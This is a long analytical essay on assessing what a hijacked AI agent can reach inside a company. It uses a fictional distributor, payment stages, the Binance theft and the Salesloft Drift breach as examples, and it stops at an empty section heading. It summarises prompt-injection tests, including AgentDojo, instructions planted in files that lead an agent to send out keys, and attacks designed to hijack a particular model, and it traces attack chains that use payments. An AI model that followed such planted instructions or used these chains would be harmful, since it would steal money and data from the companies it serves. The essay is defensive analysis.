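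Permission and authority are easy to confuse. In *Permity*, a post to an access control mailing list, Nicol (2026) proposed a new word to cover both, and Alan Karp replied with an example of how they differ. Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file that holds a home page. Someone who looked only at permissions might conclude that the file was a good place for a secret. But the server shows the contents to anyone who requests the page, so every visitor has authority to see them. Karp adds that authority changes whenever the server's behaviour changes, even if the permissions stay the same.

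An agent's reach is the authority it has while an attacker controls it. The distributor's agent has no permission to ship anything, but it can change a delivery address. The warehouse sends goods to the address on file, so the agent has authority over where they go.

Nobody can predict exactly how every program and person around the agent will behave. Miller and Shapiro therefore calculate bounds, which allow a question such as "could Bob ever read this file?" to be answered with a reliable "no" or a "maybe". The loosest bound uses only the arrangement of permissions and treats every program as hostile. An assessor can tighten it by relying on the known behaviour of particular programs, such as a payment system that rejects payments above $20,000. The assessor should write down each behaviour the tighter bound relies on, because the "no" becomes unreliable if that behaviour changes. *Permission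 and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of permission, authority and their bounds.

### The distributor's agent, round by round

The table below applies the calculation to the invented distributor. The example assumes that an attacker steers the agent's tool calls, that the payment system pays whatever account is on the supplier's record, and that the warehouse ships to the address on file. The agent starts with six privileges: reading incoming email, sending email, reading customer records, changing delivery addresses, changing suppliers' bank details, and releasing payments.

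| Round | What the attacker can bring about | What it builds on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A supplier's record shows the attacker's bank account | Changing bank details |
| 1 | Any or all customers have a wrong delivery address | Changing delivery addresses |
| 1 | Any customer's record is in the agent's working text | Reading customer records |
| 1 | A supplier receives money the company does not owe | Releasing payments |
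| 1 | An employee receives a false request from the agent's own address | Sending email |
| 2 | A supplier's payment arrives in the attacker's account | The changed bank details, and releasing payments |
| 2 | Customer records leave the company | The records in the working text, and sending email |
| 2 | Goods go to an address the attacker chose | The changed delivery address, and the warehouse's routine |
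| 2 | A customer receives a false invoice that quotes real details | The records in the working text, and sending email |
| 2 | The employee raises the agent's payment limit | The false request, and the employee's trust |
| 3 | A supplier who asks about a missing payment gets a false explanation | The diverted payment, and reading and sending email |
| 3 | A customer pays the false invoice | The false invoice, and the customer's trust |
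| 3 | A payment above the old limit arrives in the attacker's account | The raised limit, the changed bank details, and releasing payments |
| 4 | Nothing new | |

A permissions review would find only the first five rows, none of which is theft by an outsider. The diverted payment, leaked records and misdirected goods all appear in the second round. The row on delivery addresses covers all the addresses at once, so the map includes scrambling every one of them.

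An assessor can also read the map backwards. Ammann and colleagues start from an attacker's goal and trace its preconditions back to the starting facts, which produces a chain with no unnecessary steps. For a diverted payment, the distributor would find the change of bank details and the release of the payment. Taking away the agent's right to change bank details would block that chain, but it would not protect the money from a dishonest supplier already on file, who could receive it in the first round with no change of details. The assessor therefore needs to look for every chain that ends in a given loss and consider who the attacker might be.

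Three of the rows belong on the map as "maybe" because they depend on a person believing a message, and a cautious employee or customer might not. The distributor could change the entry for raising the payment limit to "no" if the payment system accepted a new limit only from two managers signed in under their own accounts.

### How the attacker's control changes the map

The privileges in the starting set depend on how much control the attacker has, so the distributor should repeat the calculation for each degree.

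| Attacker's control | Starting facts | Change to the distributor's map |
|---|---|---|
| Influences what the agent reads | The agent reads a message the attacker wrote | If the agent keeps to its job, it may still accept false bank details or a false address, but it will not copy records in bulk |
| Steers tool calls | The agent's six privileges, within the limits its tools enforce | The map is the one above |
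| Holds the credentials | Everything the service account may do, at any hour | Limits in the tools' own code disappear, and operations for which the agent has no tool appear |
| Controls the machine | The same, plus the files, network connections and secrets on the machine | Each account whose password or key is on the machine adds its own privileges |

The top row is the least reliable because it holds only if the agent treats a hostile message purely as information about a supplier or customer. Under David C's rule, the company can't assume that. Anyone who can email the distributor's agent might get it to follow instructions, so the company should use the map for steered tool calls even when the attacker has only sent an email.

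An attacker can gain more control without a separate break-in if one of the agent's tools gives access to the machine. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a coding agent that runs commands on a machine where keys are stored in environment variables, which are settings that any command can read. An instruction planted in a project's documentation can lead the agent to run a command that sends those keys off the machine. The paper also describes a well-isolated agent that can start an automated build-and-release process. That process runs with credentials for live systems, so the agent gains authority over them that its own permissions do not show.

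Goel tested these problems on an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which could read and write files, run commands, make web requests and start a pipeline. Goel ran each of four scenarios ten times without defences and ten times with them. Without defences, the agent went beyond its task in 40% of runs where it had a command tool it did not need, in 90% of runs where a file contained planted instructions, and in every run that tested secrets in the environment or a chain of scripts. Because the scenarios were built to expose these weaknesses, we cannot infer from the forty undefended runs how often they occur at work, and newer models may behave differently. But the paths exist, so a map should include them. The distributor's agent cannot run commands, so these paths are closed to it. If an engineer later gave it a tool for running scripts, an attacker who steered its tool calls might soon obtain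 its credentials as well.

### Spread through agents and staff who trust the agent

In the procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, other agents have come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs and trust its actions without checking. The calculation starts with the compromised tool and adds the procurement agent's privileges. A later round may then add the privileges of each agent that trusts the procurement agent. The audit logs record the resulting activity as the work of a trusted agent, which delays detection.

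The agencies' guidance also describes a customer-support agent that uses a scheduling component from another company. The support agent's system checks permissions at start-up and stores the results, so an attacker who compromises the component can use account-management functions that should need a fresh check each time. Because little separates this agent from those that handle billing and refunds, the attacker then moves on to them, although a map of the support agent's own permissions would not include refunds.

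Some of these links are technical, such as a shared password, and some consist only of messages. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models them as two separate networks. On the technical network, a compromise passes along each link with probability q. On the message network, a compromised agent sends a request that looks authorised, and the receiving agent agrees with probability p and acts with its own legitimate permissions. The model assumes that the links are random and independent, and that an agent that has taken the harmful action spreads it on both networks.

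Suppose agents in a large group have an average of c technical links and c′ message links each. If a technical link passes on the compromise with probability q and a messaged agent agrees with probability p, a compromised agent passes the compromise to about cq + c′p others. If this number is above 1, the compromise can spread to a sizeable share of the group. For example, if each agent has three technical links with q = 0.2 and can message five others with p = 0.1, the technical links alone give 0.6, and the compromise would probably die out. The messages add 0.5, which brings the total to 1.1. Real companies do not connect their agents at random, so the threshold is only a rough guide. The probabilities do not matter for a map of reach, so the assessor should draw a link wherever the receiving agent might agree.

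Employees are vulnerable to the same kind of request. A member of the distributor's finance team who has received hundreds of accurate messages from the agent has good reason to believe the next one. The request comes from a genuine company address, so a check for forged senders will not catch it.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) gives a way to calculate how far an agent's influence can spread. One agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can communicate directly. Parisel treats direct communication as running both ways, because an agent that only receives tasks can still send back misleading results. An agent's *effective autonomy* consists of its own actions and those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others. Parisel presents this as a cautious screening method and does not claim that every path would let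 one agent command another.

Parisel's graph also omits links whose potential influence falls below a threshold the company chooses. The influence score measures how far apart in the company the two agents' resources are and how sensitive those resources are. In Parisel's worked example, one agent can pass decisions to another, but the graph omits the link because both work with resources in the same finance department. Omitting such links may help a reviewer looking for surprising connections between departments, but it would be a mistake in a map of reach, since a theft can happen entirely within finance. Setting the threshold to zero keeps every link.

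*Airlock* (2026), a system for containing trouble among cooperating agents, keeps a tree of which agent gave authority to which and a separate graph of how outputs pass from task to task. Having both is useful for mapping, because an agent's false output can reach agents that never received any authority from it. *Airlock* covers only faults and misbehaving agents that do not adapt to evade its controls, so its containment may not hold against a skilled attacker.

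### An experiment on harm passing between agents

In *HARP*, Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026) measured how far interference with one agent changes the work of others. They built a simulated finance system with seven specialist agents: policy, customer service, risk, compliance, fraud, financial analysis and portfolio management. A router passes each request to the relevant specialists, and a decision step with fixed rules approves or rejects it. A transfer must pass policy, risk, fraud and compliance checks. The specialists all ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model.

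The researchers ran each request twice from the same database state, once without interference and once with it. They tested four kinds of interference: one compromised specialist, several compromised specialists working together, corrupted information that several agents shared, and interference that was delayed or persisted in memory. Each kind had three scenarios of 100 requests, and half of the requests triggered the attack.

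The researchers scored how far each agent's output departed from the clean run, using differences in numbers, names, wording and decisions as well as ratings from two AI judges. Local harm is the total score for the agents or information channels under attack, and global harm is the total score for all agents that took part. *Harm amplification* is global harm divided by local harm. An attack counted as successful if the interference took effect, no defence blocked it and the system completed the task.

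| Interference, with no defence | Successful attacks | Local harm | Global harm | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One compromised specialist | 58% | 0.22 | 0.87 | 3.91 |
| Several working together | 69% | 0.74 | 1.09 | 1.47 |
| Corrupted shared information | 71% | 0.76 | 1.20 | 1.64 |
| Delayed or persistent | 60% | 0.78 | 1.12 | 1.49 |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that a single compromised specialist produces the strongest amplification. Part of that result comes from how the amplification ratio is calculated. If five agents depart equally from their clean runs, the ratio is 5 when the attacker controls one of them and about 1.7 when the attacker controls three. The single specialist produced the lowest global harm in the table. Some of the measured spread may also be ordinary variation, since a language model can word the same answer differently on two clean runs.

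In one scenario, the attacker made the risk specialist understate the risk of an account or transfer. These attacks succeeded 88% of the time, with an amplification of 4.62. The risk specialist cannot approve a transfer, but later agents treat its rating as evidence. A map of its permissions would therefore show only a harmless-looking rating and leave out its authority over the transfer. A defence that compared each specialist's finished work with its evidence reduced the success rate of single-specialist attacks from 58% to 25%, but it also cut the share of harmless requests handled correctly from 100% to 67%. Rahman and colleagues note that their simulated tools and data limit how far the results apply elsewhere, and that they did not test attackers who adapt.

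### A bound on delegated reach

Muruaga tries to limit in advance what a compromised agent can reach when agents delegate work to each other. The authority starts with a person, p₀, passes to a first agent, p₁, and continues down a chain of sub-agents. Each member of the chain has a scope, which lists the resources, kinds of action and classes of data it may use, along with combinations of actions it may not. It also has a budget. Every resource r has a score, blast(r), between 0 and 1, which reflects how many people or systems it affects, how hard the damage is to undo, and how sensitive the data is. The *maximal blast radius* of the chain's member pᵢ is

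BRmax(pᵢ) = R(S(pᵢ)) ∩ { r : blast(r) ≤ βmax(pᵢ) − βconsumed(pᵢ) }

Here R(S(pᵢ)) is the set of resources in the member's scope, βmax is its budget ceiling, and βconsumed is the budget already used along the chain. The resulting set includes a resource only if it is in scope and its score fits within the remaining budget. This is closer to a measure of reach than to an amount of money or a number of records.

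Muruaga's illustrative scores include 0.72 for a customer record, 0.78 for sending outside email and 0.40 for a shared team document. If the distributor's agent had all three in scope, a ceiling of 0.9 and nothing yet spent, it could use all of them. If it delegated a task, Muruaga's default setting would multiply the ceiling by 0.7, leaving the sub-agent with 0.63, which is enough only for the document. If the first agent had already spent 0.3, the sub-agent would have 0.33 left and could not use the document either.

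Muruaga proves that BRmax(pᵢ) ⊆ BRmax(pᵢ₋₁), meaning that the maximal blast radius of each member of the chain falls within that of the member that delegated to it. Scope and remaining budget can only shrink at each handover, so the set of resources that satisfies both conditions cannot grow. If an attacker compromises a sub-agent, the scope and budget at that point in the chain limit the damage.

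The guarantee assumes that software outside the model narrows the scope at each handover, that every sub-agent inherits the budget already spent, and that each resource has the same score throughout the chain. It also assumes that every action passes through the software that checks requests, and that the attacker has not compromised that software. The theorem allows the bound to stay the same from one agent to the next, so delegation shrinks it only if the company sets tighter limits. In Muruaga's own tests, all 99 delegation scenarios, with two to eight handovers, gave the expected result.

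The theorem limits a compromised sub-agent's permission, meaning what it can do itself, but not its influence on its parent agent. Muruaga's system treats a sub-agent's message as data, so the message cannot enlarge the parent's scope, but it can affect how the parent uses that scope. If the distributor's agent asked a sub-agent to check a supplier's bank details, the sub-agent could return a false account number, and the parent could then send the payment there. A map of the sub-agent's reach should therefore include anything its parent could do based on its answer.

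### Whether such a map is practical

A large company may have thousands of accounts and far more permissions, so a map that lists every possible sequence of actions quickly becomes unmanageable. Ammann and colleagues cite an earlier method that took two hours to analyse a network of five machines and eight exploits, and produced a graph with 5,948 points and 68,364 arrows. Their own method would need at most 229 points for the same network, because it records each fact once instead of recording every combination. The work grows at most in proportion to the number of exploits times the square of the number of facts, whereas the number of combinations can grow exponentially.

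The spread of permissions has been proved decidable in at least three protection systems, meaning that a general method can work out where permissions can spread. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed in 1976 that someone can design rules for which no such method works. Miller and Shapiro think this result is commonly misread as ruling out such calculations altogether.

Adding agents requires little extra computation. Parisel's method compares up to n(n − 1)m² pairs of actions for n agents with at most m actions each. For 100 agents with 50 actions each, that is about 25 million comparisons, which an ordinary computer can handle easily. The distributor's map is small because one privilege covers all 400,000 customer records, so they need only one row. Records need a separate row only if they have different protection or lead to different consequences.

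Keeping the map current is harder. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a trusted registry of agents, periodically comparing it with the agents actually running, and denying access to any that are unlisted. Parisel would repeat the analysis whenever permissions, resources or approval steps change. Even that can miss changes in an agent's authority, which Karp observed can occur while permissions stay the same. If the distributor's warehouse stopped phoning customers to confirm new addresses, the agent's reach would grow without anyone editing its account.

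A missing link in a map is a more serious error than an outdated one, because it produces a false "no", while an outdated link produces an unnecessary "maybe" that wastes some of a reviewer's time. Muruaga tested a list of forbidden combinations of actions on 544 simulated data thefts. The complete list blocked all of them, but when one pair of actions was missing from the list, 39.9% succeeded. An assessor who is unsure whether a link exists should therefore include it until someone checks.

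The links most likely to be missing from the map are those that depend on people's trust, because no system records them. The distributor would have to ask its finance and warehouse staff which of the agent's messages they act on without checking, and ask again when their routines change.

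## Payments and other financial systems

A company's payment to a supplier goes through about six stages, and at most of them someone trusts what an earlier stage produced. The harm a compromised agent can do depends on which stages it controls.

### The stages of a payment

The process starts with the supplier record, which holds the supplier's name, address and bank account. Anyone who can edit the bank account can redirect later payments. The edit itself moves no money, so it may attract little notice, and it lasts until someone corrects it. If the distributor's agent changed the account of a supplier that bills every week, payments would keep going to the wrong account after the attacker had lost control of the agent. The attacker might not need permission to make payments, because an honest clerk or another program would release the next one. Payroll has the same weakness, because the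 software pays each employee at the account on file, and permission to edit that account is enough to divert a salary.

The next stage is the invoice, which many companies compare with the purchase order and the warehouse's record of what arrived. Accountants call this check three-way matching. An agent that controlled only the invoice stage could enter a false bill or raise an amount, but the matching would usually expose the fraud unless the agent could also write the order or the warehouse record. The distributor does not do this matching, so nothing at this stage would stop a false invoice.

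At the approval stage, someone with authority over the budget agrees to pay. An agent with the right to approve can make a false invoice look like a genuine debt by approving it. An agent that only summarises invoices for a manager has far fewer permissions but may have nearly as much control over what gets paid, because a manager with sixty items to approve in a morning will probably read the summaries and skip the invoices.

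Release is the instruction to the bank to pay. An agent that controlled release and nothing else could pay bills early, twice or in the wrong amount, but only to accounts already on record. That would help a dishonest supplier but be of little use to a stranger. The banks then move the money, which is called settlement. The company's agent has no part in settlement, but it may have chosen the payment method, and a faster method leaves less time to stop a theft.

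Finally, in reconciliation, the company compares the bank's statement with its own accounts. Controlling this stage does not let the agent take money, but it can let the agent hide a theft. The agent might match a stolen payment to an old invoice, or record the missing amount as a bank charge. This lengthens the *detection time*, the time from the first hostile action until someone stops the agent.

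The distributor's agent controls suppliers' bank details and also releases payments to them, with no approval required between changing the details and sending the money. It does not reconcile the accounts, but it does answer suppliers' emails about missing payments.

Other financial systems combine or reorder these stages. An agent that can issue refunds without a second signature both approves and releases a payment to a customer. One that can raise a customer's credit limit makes no payment, but it allows goods to ship before anyone has paid for them. An assessor should ask which stages each privilege covers, regardless of its name in the software.

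### Separation of duties

Accountants have long guarded against dishonest clerks through *separation of duties*, which means splitting a sensitive process so that no single party can complete it. Companies commonly give the right to create or edit payees and the right to pay them to different parties. A clerk with both rights could invent a supplier, give it her own account number and pay it, and the payment would look like an ordinary purchase in the books. If she could only create the supplier, she would need a colleague to release the money, and that colleague might refuse, ask about the goods or report her.

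The distributor might keep this split among its staff and still lose it through the agent. Suppose one clerk is allowed to edit supplier records and another to release payments. The agent's service account can do both, so anyone who controls the agent can too. The agent cannot create suppliers, but it can give an existing supplier a new account number, which has much the same effect. A clerk without the right to edit bank details could also ask the agent to change them, much as the employee in the Australian Signals Directorate's scenario had a software-update agent clean up the firewall logs.

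Payment software can enforce the split by refusing to let one user edit a payee and then approve a payment to it. This rule compares user accounts, so if the distributor gave its agent a separate service account for each job, the agent could do both without breaking the rule. Using two separate agents would be an improvement, but only if an attacker could not compromise both in the same way. For example, one break-in could capture both agents if they ran on the same machine, and one email could mislead both if they read the same mailbox.

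A person is a more independent second party if they have a source of information besides the agent. To check a change of bank details, the approver usually calls the supplier on a phone number the company already had. An approver who reads only the agent's explanation can't tell whether it is true.

Separating the right to change a supplier's account details from the right to make payments has a known weakness, even when people hold those rights. A forged email can persuade one honest clerk to change a supplier's account, and another honest clerk may then pay it, with both following the procedure. A small company may also have only one person in its finance office. Neither problem justifies giving an agent both rights. The first can be addressed by independently checking that the account change is genuine, and a company with one clerk can ask its bank to hold any payment to a new account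 until the owner confirms it.

### The Binance theft

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $6.3 billion on 29 October 2026 because an attacker got the exchange's own systems to sign payments. Binance published an initial report on 3 November. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the report at length and gives the fullest account of how the attacker got in.

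The money was in hot wallets, which are stores of cryptocurrency connected to the internet. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026), a newsletter article from the day after the theft, explains that exchanges use such wallets to pay withdrawals immediately, with no person approving each one. One of the wallets involved had made 18.9 million outgoing payments. The blockchain's computers accept a transfer from a wallet only if it has a valid digital signature, and Binance had an internal signing service that produced these signatures.

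Reaching that service took about five months. The report calls the three engineers A, B and C.

| Date in 2026 | What the attacker used | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|
| June | A tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software, which Engineer A found through a search advertisement | Knowledge of A's role on the wallet team and of A's colleagues |
| September | A fake job interview with Engineer B, which ended in a coding test that contained malware | Control of B's work computer |
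| 20 October | B's computer and an internal AI tool | Control of the computers of A and C, both wallet developers |
| After reaching A's computer | A token stored there | The right to deploy containers, which are packaged programs that run on a company's servers |
| 29 October, 17:15 to 19:56 | C's computer and A's stolen credentials | A malicious script running in a new container, with access to the signing service |
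| 29 October, from 20:05 UTC | The signing service | Valid signatures on transfers out of the hot wallets |

Binance noticed the June infection and replaced A's computer and all the related credentials, so the token that the attacker found in October was presumably newer. But the attacker still had the information it had gathered about who worked on the wallets.

Someone posing as a project director approached B through a genuine recruitment site. B then had an interview with a fake HR employee and, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026), a second with a supposed chief executive. B downloaded the coding test onto a work computer, where the malware got past the security software.

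Once the transfers began, 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, left five wallets in four minutes. The Defiant's *Binance Attacker Splits $292 Million in XRP Across Six Wallets* (2026) puts the value of that XRP at less than 5% of the total loss, which also included bitcoin, ether and other currencies. Donnelly estimated that most of the money left within about twenty minutes.

According to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), an internal alert about large transfers led Binance to investigate and suspend withdrawals, but the last unauthorised transfer came at 23:56, nearly four hours after the first. Radar Digital reports that the transfers continued because the attacker had used the signing service to create delegations on Ethereum, one of the blockchains involved. A delegation gives some of an account's rights to a program stored on the blockchain, and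 these delegations moved money without going through Binance's withdrawal system. Binance had no procedure for revoking them and no single private key that could cancel them at once, so its staff had to work out a method during the theft. They finished revoking the delegation on one wallet at 00:10, fourteen minutes after the last transfer.

Suspending withdrawals had closed a route the attacker no longer needed. The distributor could make a similar mistake. Switching off its agent would stop an attacker from steering the agent's tool calls, but it would not restore bank details the attacker had already changed, and it might not recall payments already waiting at the bank.

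The sums are still estimates. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, posted a few hours after the last transfer, put the total at around $6.3 billion, with about $3 billion frozen. The report of 3 November lowered the frozen amount to $2.85 billion, about 45% of the total. Radar Digital notes that this amount covers assets that were frozen or intercepted but not necessarily returned, and that it could change with market prices. Binance has promised to cover its customers' losses. The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denies it (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*).

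### What the AI tool did and what the credentials did

Constantin also writes that the attackers used the internal AI tool "to take control of the exchange's wallets". This combines several steps. In the more detailed accounts, the tool's only recorded role was helping the attacker get from one engineer's computer to two others. The attacker then used the stolen credentials to start a program that could reach the signing service, and the service signed the transfers. Binance found no evidence that any private key had leaked.

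The signing service was therefore a confused deputy, since it used Binance's authority on behalf of someone who had none. A token's permissions can differ greatly from the authority it gives its holder. This token let its holder deploy a container, which sounds routine for an engineer, and a list of its permissions might not have mentioned money. But a container in that position could obtain signatures on transfers worth billions of dollars.

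Neither Muncaster nor the other press accounts explain whether the AI tool was a chatbot, a coding assistant or an agent that could act by itself, how it gave access to two more computers, or whose permissions it used. The attacker might have given the tool instructions through B's account, taken credentials that it held, or altered it to deliver malware to its users. These possibilities involve different degrees of control and call for different repairs. Binance's phrase "compromised internal AI tooling" fits all of them, so the theft is not evidence that a model obeyed hostile instructions. The findings are also preliminary, and Binance has hired outside experts to review them.

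Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the attack was new only in its use of the victim's own AI. He lists the other steps as a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and says "none of it required a model". In his view, security experts have spent years asking what attackers could do with AI and have largely neglected what attackers could do with companies' own AI tools. He calls this the first large incident in which that second question appears in the public record.

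Segal's company sells software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so he has a commercial interest in how people understand an attack that began with fake interviews. Still, his list matches the published sequence, and companies need to ask the question he raises. His claim of novelty is harder to assess. If the tool mattered because of its standing access to developers' computers, an older remote-support program with the same access would have worked just as well, and even this step would not have required a model. If the attacker persuaded a model to misuse its access, the step was new in a stronger sense.

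It is also unclear whether the theft depended on the tool. The attacker had already reached A's computer without it in June and might have found another way back. The deployment token looks harder to replace, although an attacker who controlled two wallet developers' computers might have found other credentials. A company that wants to learn from the case could start with two lists: the computers and accounts that its internal AI tools can reach, and the credentials that can start a program close to its payment systems.

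### How far payments can be reversed

Binance could not reverse the transfers, because cryptocurrency transfers are normally irreversible once the network has confirmed them. How much it could save depended largely on which currencies the attacker had taken, since some tokens have an issuer that can freeze them. Ripple, a company closely associated with XRP, froze $40.5 million of stolen RLUSD, a token it issues, according to Whale Alert's *Binance wallet breach drains about $296 million in XRP from five wallets* (2026). Ripple could not freeze the stolen XRP, but The Defiant reports that the XRP might still be intercepted at exchanges. Donnelly calculated that the attacker held $3.33 billion in assets that nobody can freeze, more than half of what was stolen.

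Card payments are among the easiest to reverse. A cardholder who disputes a payment can ask the bank that issued the card for a chargeback, which takes the money back from the seller, often weeks or months after the sale. The seller can contest it, and the card networks' rules limit which complaints qualify. A company that pays suppliers by card has a reasonable chance of recovering a fraudulent payment. A company that accepts cards may lose both the goods and the money if the real cardholder disputes a fraudulent sale.

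Bank transfers, which the distributor would probably use, fall in between. Once the money has arrived, the sender usually cannot cancel the transfer alone. The sender's bank can ask the receiving bank to freeze or return the money, which may work if the money is still in the account. Transfers are easier to reverse in slower systems. In the United States, the rules for batch transfers between bank accounts allow a sender to reverse a duplicate or misdirected payment within five banking days, but a reversal recovers nothing if the account is empty. The recipient of a wire transfer or instant payment can move the money elsewhere almost at once.

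Some countries make banks compensate victims of payment fraud, but a wholesale distributor may not qualify. The British rules on transfers made through deception protect individuals, very small businesses and charities. The distributor's bank could also point out that it received a valid instruction from the distributor's own service account. Lawyers might then have to resolve whether the distributor authorised a payment that its hijacked agent sent.

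For the distributor, the most important interval is between the payment and the first phone call to the bank. A request made the same afternoon could save most of the money. But suppliers often don't complain until an invoice is overdue, and an attacker who controls the agent's mailbox can put them off for longer. By then, a transfer that the bank could have stopped on the first day may be as hard to recover as stolen cryptocurrency.

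### Tests of agents with financial tools

The Binance case doesn't show how readily a model with payment tools follows an attacker's text, but researchers have tested this in simulations. *AgentDojo*, a test environment that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, includes a simulated bank account with tools for reading files, listing past transactions and sending money. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a file, and the researchers can hide an instruction in the bill. The attack succeeds if the agent follows that instruction, for example by sending money to another account.

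In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, reported in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* that it had used *AgentDojo* to test an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Specialists from the institute and its British counterpart then designed new attacks for this model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time. Trying each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, because a model that refuses an instruction once may follow it on another attempt.

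These rates are not specific to the banking tools, and the model is now old, so newer models may well resist the same attacks. The increase from 11% to 81% is more informative than either number, because it came entirely from the attackers' effort and the model stayed the same. A company that tests its agent only with well-known attacks may therefore get a reassuring result that would not hold against a determined attacker. Repeated attempts are also a risk for the distributor, because anyone can email its agent as often as they like.

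The 2026 experiments involving finance tested different things. Rahman and colleagues started with specialist agents that the attacker already controlled, so their success rates don't show how hard those agents would have been to hijack. Zhang and Jiang measured how well particular defences catch harmful actions.

None of these tests took place in a working finance department. The *AgentDojo* account resembles a private person's, with no purchase orders to check payments against and no second approver. Neither it nor Rahman and colleagues' simulated finance system includes a clerk who knows that a supplier never changes banks, or a bank that calls about an unusual payment. These checks might stop many of the attacks that succeed in a simulation, although staff who have come to trust the agent might fail to question others.

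To estimate how often theft would succeed, the distributor would need to know how many hostile invoices reach agents that can pay them, how many of those the agents pay, and how much money the banks recover. These tests don't provide those figures, and a company that has lost money this way has little reason to publish them. The distributor could estimate part of this itself by running its agent on a copy of the payment system, having someone write false invoices and requests to change bank details, and counting how many payments reach the point of release and how many its own staff catch.

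## Customer records and accounts

An agent that works with customers can do lasting harm even without payment tools. Customer-service and sales agents usually use a customer relationship management system (CRM), the database where a company keeps its contacts, sales and support conversations. Such an agent may be able to read records, change accounts, and write to customers in the company's name. Each ability gives an attacker something different, and some of the damage is much easier for the company to repair than the rest.

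### Reading, changing and writing

Read access to customer records gives an attacker information to sell, use for extortion or use in a later attack. The company cannot undo the disclosure, because nobody can confirm that every copy is gone. At best, it can make some of the information useless. It can cancel a leaked password in a minute, but the customer's name, home address and past orders will still be accurate.

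An attacker who can change the email address on a customer's account can request a new password and lock the customer out. An attacker who can issue refunds can pay out the company's money, and the company's chance of getting it back depends on the payment method. The company can reverse most other account changes if it keeps the old values and can tell which changes were hostile. But restoring an account does not undo what the attacker did with it in the meantime, such as reading private messages.

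An attacker who writes to customers through the agent has the company's credibility. The company cannot recall an email that a customer has read. It can send a correction, but this helps only customers who have not yet acted on the false message.

The distributor's agent has all three powers, though all it can do to customers' accounts is change delivery addresses. It cannot reset a password or issue a refund.

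### The theft through Salesloft Drift

In August 2025, an attacker used a chat agent's credentials to copy customer data from hundreds of companies. The agent was Salesloft's Drift, which businesses put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many of those businesses had connected Drift to their Salesforce CRM. For each connection, Drift held an OAuth token, a credential that lets one program use another without a password.

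The attacker got the tokens from Salesloft, the company that makes Drift. Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarises an investigation by the security firm Mandiant, which found that the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June. The attacker then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. The attacker did not have to mislead the chat agent, so a model that was harder to mislead or a better filter on its input would not have helped.

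*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives Google's account of the campaign. Cloudflare (2025), an internet services company and one of the victims, published a timeline of its own case. Together, the three accounts give the following sequence.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | The attacker uses Salesloft's GitHub account and downloads code |
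| 8 August | Earliest known use of the stolen tokens against Salesforce customers |
| 9 August | The attacker reads email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts |
| 12 August, 22:14 UTC | The attacker logs in to Cloudflare's CRM |
| 13 to 16 August | The attacker studies the CRM, takes some support-case data and counts the cases |
| 17 August, 11:11:56 to 11:15:18 | The attacker copies the text of Cloudflare's support cases |
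| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's tokens |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies its affected customers |

The detection time at Cloudflare was nearly eight days, from the first login to the revocation of the tokens, and Cloudflare didn't learn of the attack until three days after that. The main copying job took 202 seconds, so a security team that responded an hour later would have saved none of that data. A team would have had a better chance of preventing the copying in the days before, while the attacker was counting records and looking up the system's usage limits. Cloudflare believes the attacker wanted to stay within those limits to avoid detection.

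The attacker also deleted the copying job 24 seconds after it finished, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from other logs. The stolen text included whatever customers had typed into support requests, but not attachments. Cloudflare searched the text, found 104 of its own access tokens and replaced them. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

Larsen and colleagues concluded that the attacker mainly wanted such credentials, and saw the attacker search the stolen data for passwords and keys to cloud services. On a map of reach, each working key in the support conversations adds its privileges, often in a customer's systems, to the attacker's starting facts. The privilege to read those conversations is therefore more dangerous than it looks on a list of permissions. The distributor should find out whether its 400,000 records have a free-text field, and what its customers and staff have typed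 there.

Austin Larsen told the news site CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*. Their losses varied. CyberScoop reported that the security company Zscaler lost names, business email addresses, phone numbers, licensing and commercial details, and the text of some support cases.

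The attacker had less access to the email accounts in the table, because Drift's email tokens opened only the accounts that a customer had specifically connected to Drift, not others at the same company. However, those tokens were revoked later. Salesloft and Salesforce cut off the CRM connections on 20 August, but Google revoked the email tokens only after its investigators confirmed the misuse on 28 August. A company that has to shut an agent out needs a list of every credential the agent holds, or it may cancel one and leave another working.

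A similar theft in 2026 involved no reported AI agent. Klue, whose software gathers information for sales teams, detected a breach on 12 June. A *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, warned that the attacker had reached data in the CRMs of Klue's clients and was extorting those clients. One client, the security company HackerOne, said in its *Security Advisory* that the attacker had copied business contacts and sales information through Klue's connection to HackerOne's CRM. In both cases, the data was exposed through a supplier that had standing access to many companies' records. A chat agent gives companies one more reason to grant such access, but an assessor should examine the access whether or not a model uses it.

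### EchoLeak and ForcedLeak

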